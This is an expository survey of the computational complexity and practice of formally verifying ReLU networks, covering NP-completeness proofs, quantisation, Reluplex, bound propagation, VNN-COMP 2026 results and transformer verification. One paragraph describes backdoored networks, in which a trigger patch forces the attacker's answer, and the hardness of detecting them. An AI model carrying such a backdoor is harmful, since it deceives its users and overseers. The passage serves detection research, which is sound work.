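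They also study whether a network of width 4, run repeatedly on its own output as in a control loop, reaches a given region within T steps. This problem is NP-complete if T is written as a row of T marks, so that the query's length grows with the number of steps. If T is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXP, the version of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can answer every query.

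### Random noise on the weights

The reductions depend on carefully chosen weights, whereas training produces irregular ones. Hard networks might therefore be rare, and small random changes to their weights might make them easy to verify. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on specially constructed examples but fast on average after small random changes to them.

In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considers a network whose weights and biases an adversary chooses between −1 and 1. Independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, then changes each value, and rounding keeps the values rational. Soltanalian proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary might choose, assuming that randomized algorithms with a small chance of error cannot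 solve every NP problem in polynomial time (NP ⊄ BPP). The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per ReLU.

An ordinary 3-SAT reduction would fail under the noise. The best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula may violate only one clause, which changes the output by a fixed amount, while the combined effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian instead uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The maximum output of Soltanalian's network is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can violate.

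For 6,000 clauses, the maximum is 2,000 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1,800 otherwise. With the threshold at 1,900, the noise must shift the output by at least 100 to change the answer. Soltanalian's upper bound on the shift averages about 54. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the same noise level works for networks of every size. The probability of a changed answer is at most e^(−m/8).

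Soltanalian notes that the theorem is about networks chosen by an adversary and does not predict how long verifiers take on typical trained networks. The theorem also does not rule out fast algorithms for special cases, such as a fixed number of inputs. The noise is small compared with weights close to 1, and the theorem does not cover much larger noise.

### Computer arithmetic

The results so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Quantised networks use few bits per number, often eight or fewer. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that a version of the verification problem for these networks is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that quantisation makes verification harder. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, contains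 NP and is probably larger.

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase to the constraints, not to quantisation. With linear constraints, verifying quantised networks is NP-complete, as in exact arithmetic. Membership in NP is easier to prove here because every input value has a limited number of bits. A satisfying input is therefore short, so the witness from the 2017 proof works without further argument. For hardness, the 3-SAT gadgets need only simple constants such as ½ and 1, and enough bits to count the clauses.

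Henzinger and colleagues used bit-vector constraints, which can combine the individual bits of the outputs with "and", "or" and "not". Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete even with these constraints if the query gives the network in its quantised form. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the query gives exact weights and specifies the number format separately, because a short query can then specify a format with very many bits. For example, a width of one billion bits takes only ten digits to write. In the reduction by Henzinger and colleagues, each number has 2ᵏ bits, one for each assignment to k true/false variables, so a single bitwise operation can evaluate part of a formula for all 2ᵏ assignments.

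The known PSPACE-hardness proof relies on both bit-level constraints and unrealistically long numbers. Alsmann and colleagues argue that with linear constraints the problem stays in NP, even when the number format is part of the query. Their proof assumes that the weights can be converted to that format in polynomial time, which is doubtful for a weight like ⅓ in a format with a billion bits. Networks that are already quantised avoid this problem.

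### Questions harder than NP

Some security questions are harder than ordinary verification even for simple networks. A network with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch of particular pixels, and then always gives the answer the attacker wants. Detecting a backdoor means deciding whether some trigger works on all inputs. Wurm proves that this is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if each pixel of the trigger has finitely many possible values. A polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier therefore cannot settle it, unless the hierarchy collapses. Wurm also shows that verification with uncertain weights remains as hard as solving polynomial systems when the uncertainty in each weight shrinks as the network grows. This is compatible with Soltanalian's setting because the verifier there sees the weights after the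 noise has changed them, while in Wurm's problem the weights are unknown and a safety proof must cover every combination of possible values. Wurm's hardness proof uses some of the unknown weights in two places in the network, and the complexity without such sharing is open.

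## What the bound means for verifying large models

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm answers every verification query in polynomial time. The theorem concerns the hardest queries of each size, so it does not determine how long any particular query takes. The same is true of Soltanalian's result about random noise on the weights.

The theorem also does not rule out useful running times on the hardest queries. An algorithm that took 1.001ⁿ steps on a query of size n would be compatible with P ≠ NP, because 1.001ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial. For n = 10,000, however, it would take only about 22,000 steps, whereas an algorithm that took n³ steps would take a trillion. Whether anyone can verify a given network depends on the network, the property and the available tools.

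### Short counterexamples and long proofs

An unsafe network always has a short counterexample, but a safe one may have no comparably short proof.

If every safe network had a polynomial-length proof of safety, checkable in polynomial time, then every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability, because the reduction from 3-SAT turns each such formula into a safe network. NP would then equal co-NP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

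A typical safety proof divides the query into cases by fixing some ReLUs as active or inactive. In each case it derives a contradiction from the constraints, for instance by adding multiples of them to get 0 ≥ 1. Each case needs only a short argument, so the length of the proof depends mainly on the number of cases. A network with m ReLUs may need up to 2ᵐ cases, although one case often covers a huge number of activation patterns.

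### Reluplex in 2017

Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance because the problem is NP-complete, and they designed Reluplex to delay splitting into cases as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, which starts from values that violate some constraints of a linear program and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU an input variable s and an output variable y, and also lets them temporarily violate y = max(0, s).

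The worked example in the Reluplex paper amounts to the absolute-value network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) with 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1. All variables start at 0, so y is too small. Reluplex raises y and the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5 as well. The second ReLU then has input −0.5 and output 0, which is correct. Reluplex has found a solution without guessing which ReLUs are active.

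If Reluplex has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits on that ReLU, trying first one state and then the other. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often narrowed these ranges enough to fix the state of all the rest.

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 ReLUs, which gives 2³⁰⁰ or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. For one property, Reluplex found proofs for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other 4. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, an average of roughly 37,000 splits per network.

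Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs of one network. The table shows two of them.

| Radius δ | Point 1 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | proof, 57 s | proof, 6 s |
| 0.025 | proof, 609 s | proof, 221 s |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 s | proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 s | proof, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 s | proof, 14,560 s |

The network has 300 ReLUs in every row, yet the time for point 5 grows from 6 seconds to more than four hours. The number of conceivable activation patterns is therefore a poor predictor of how long a proof takes. A larger radius lets more ReLUs switch, which leaves more cases to exclude. At point 1, the slowest query is the proof at radius 0.025. Queries at larger radii are faster because a single counterexample ends the search.

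### Bounds and branching

The leading tools today first compute bounds on the output and split only if the bounds are too loose. A small network shows how this works:

y = 2 · max(0, x) − max(0, 2x), with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 0.5. The two terms always cancel, so y is 0, but a verifier has to work that out.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value of each node. Both terms lie between 0 and 2, so it concludes that y ≤ 2. A family of methods called CROWN also tracks how the nodes depend on the input. If the input s of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

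λs ≤ max(0, s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper line gives 2 · max(0, x) ≤ x + 1, and the lower line with λ = ½ gives max(0, 2x) ≥ x. Together they give y ≤ 1, which is still not enough.

Branch and bound now splits on the first ReLU. If it is active, then x ≥ 0, the second ReLU is active too, and y = 2x − 2x = 0. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and both terms are 0. Both cases satisfy y ≤ 0.5, so the property holds.

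An incomplete verifier stops after computing bounds and returns "unknown" if they are too loose. A complete verifier keeps splitting the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take exponentially long. A correctly working verifier of either kind reports a proof only when the property holds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how α,β-CROWN, the most successful complete verifier, adjusts the slopes λ to tighten the bounds and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

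### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares verifiers on shared benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. On the main track, α,β-CROWN correctly answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the queries came from a benchmark of small networks with 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved every query in that benchmark and 91% of the rest. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 queries.

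| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Time limit per query | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

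The collision-avoidance networks that kept Reluplex running for days are now easy to verify. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for dozens of these queries, helped by both faster hardware and better algorithms.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of its queries. Some of those queries change only a single pixel, which keeps the input range small.

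The shares don't estimate how hard typical queries are, because people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy ones. Six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify give a better indication. With 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 robustness queries about them unsolved. Such training reduces accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to withstand the largest changes, 8/255 per color value, label only about 57% of unaltered images correctly.

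The sat_relu benchmark tests verifiers on the kind of network used in the NP-hardness proof. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. He translated each into a network with one hidden layer of at most 700 ReLUs, using gadgets modeled on those in the *Reluplex* appendix. One output checks the clauses. The other is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, and the query requires it to be at most 0, which excludes the intermediate values that the 2017 gadget allowed.

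Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 queries. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns what happens as formulas grow without limit. Ordinary SAT solvers also easily solve random formulas with 100 variables. Manino designed the benchmark to catch bugs, since the correct answers are known in advance. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, received 14 penalties.

The competition checks counterexamples but not proofs. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organizers run that input through the network. A tool that reports a proof doesn't have to show it, and its answer stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample, so trusting unchecked answers is not always justified. Ladner and colleagues name checkable safety proofs as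 a longer-term goal.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, so computing 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ from left to right gives 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 gives 1. A proof about exact arithmetic can therefore fail to hold on a particular computer when an output is very close to the limit being verified.

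The organizers of VNN-COMP 2026 checked each counterexample by running it with a fixed software version. If the input met its constraints exactly but the output violated the output constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points. However, such a counterexample did not count against a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so the correct answer in borderline cases can depend on the software.

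Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact fractions were too slow. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations from the originals if it exceeded 10⁻⁶, but said this did not guarantee correct results. PyRAT's developers say the tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Verifiers can also model the network's rounding exactly, as the work on quantized networks shows.

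### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, and the NP-completeness theorem does not cover some of the operations they use. Their attention layers multiply computed values by each other and normalize the results with softmax, a function built from exponentials. *Reluplex* and its repair deal only with functions made of linear pieces. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the exact complexity for smooth activation functions is still open.

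In practice these operations loosen the bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) calls the products and softmax the main new difficulty, and describes transformer verification as underexplored. One can replace softmax with sparsemax, a similar function made of linear pieces, and solve the resulting problem exactly, but the proof then applies only to transformers built with sparsemax. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) keeps softmax and aims for tighter bounds on it.

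Complete verifiers can now handle some networks with many inputs, such as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP. These networks have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalization with a simpler operation. Each query allows every color value in a small image to change by 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of the 200 queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result is hard to trust. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and a false proof would probably go unnoticed on this one because the designers had removed almost all queries with counterexamples.

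Verifiers can handle much larger transformers when the number of inputs is small. Another benchmark contains image generators, some of them based on vision transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries. This fits the theoretical result that having few inputs limits how many regions a verifier has to examine.

For language models, the available guarantees are narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. Its certificates extend a finding about a model's internals, such as which token scores highest in part of an attention layer, from one input to a bounded neighborhood of that input. The method is incomplete because it approximates softmax and layer normalization, and a certificate does not show that the model's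 answers are safe. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to a bounded part of what a model can output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes translating the model into a simpler kind of machine as a step towards verification. A proof about that machine would apply to the original model only if the translation were exact or its error had a known limit.

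In VNN-COMP's language benchmark, a language model turns sentences into vectors, and a separate network with 128 ReLUs classifies the vectors, for instance by whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. The verifiers check only the small network, not the language model. α,β-CROWN found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, but a counterexample here is a vector that need not correspond to any sentence.

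Memory is another obstacle. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread verification over two GPUs. The first, which divides the computation, cut peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes in a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks it had to fall back on interval bounds, and in the deepest the resulting bounds differed from the originals by as much as 792. The second, which divides only the stored weights, reproduced the single-GPU bounds exactly and reduced peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks.

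Dividing the weights hardly helps with branch and bound, because the verifier must also store the slopes λ for every ReLU in every case it is processing. In one test, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also ran ten rounds of branch and bound on a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters and matched the results from one GPU, but they report no proof. They did obtain a proof for a larger convolutional image classifier, but it came from the bounds alone, so an incomplete verifier could have found it too.

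The transformer ran only after three software incompatibilities were fixed. Other tools have narrower support. Bright, which placed seventh in VNN-COMP, so far handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

Verifiers for large transformers therefore run into other obstacles before worst-case complexity. Bound propagation takes polynomial time, but it fails when the bounds are too loose, the data does not fit into memory or the software lacks an operation. NP-hardness becomes relevant when loose bounds force a verifier to branch, but it does not show that the queries people care about are among the hard ones. An argument that uses the theorem to conclude that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe needs the additional premise that those queries are hard. Progress on small networks is weak evidence that such a proof is possible, because bounds tend to loosen with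 depth and language models have billions of parameters.

### Stating the property

A proof also requires a precise statement of what to prove. The linear constraints that Sälzer and Lange analyze can express "the other aircraft is far away and slow" with one inequality for distance and one for speed, but nobody knows how to express "the picture shows a hairline fracture" as inequalities on pixel brightness. Allowing richer formulas would not remove the difficulty, because anyone who could write down the correct formula would already have a perfect fracture detector.

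Robustness queries avoid the problem by starting from an image that a person has labeled and covering only small changes to it. A proof then applies to images very close to that one, but not to images from new patients.

Other benchmarks use a second network to define the allowed inputs. In one from VNN-COMP, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the property to verify is that a classifier recognizes all of them. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 queries. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but they do not show that the generator captures how people's handwriting varies.

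The gap is wider for language models because no one has translated a requirement such as "never helps anyone build a weapon" into constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Even an algorithm that solved every verification query in polynomial time would not provide that translation.
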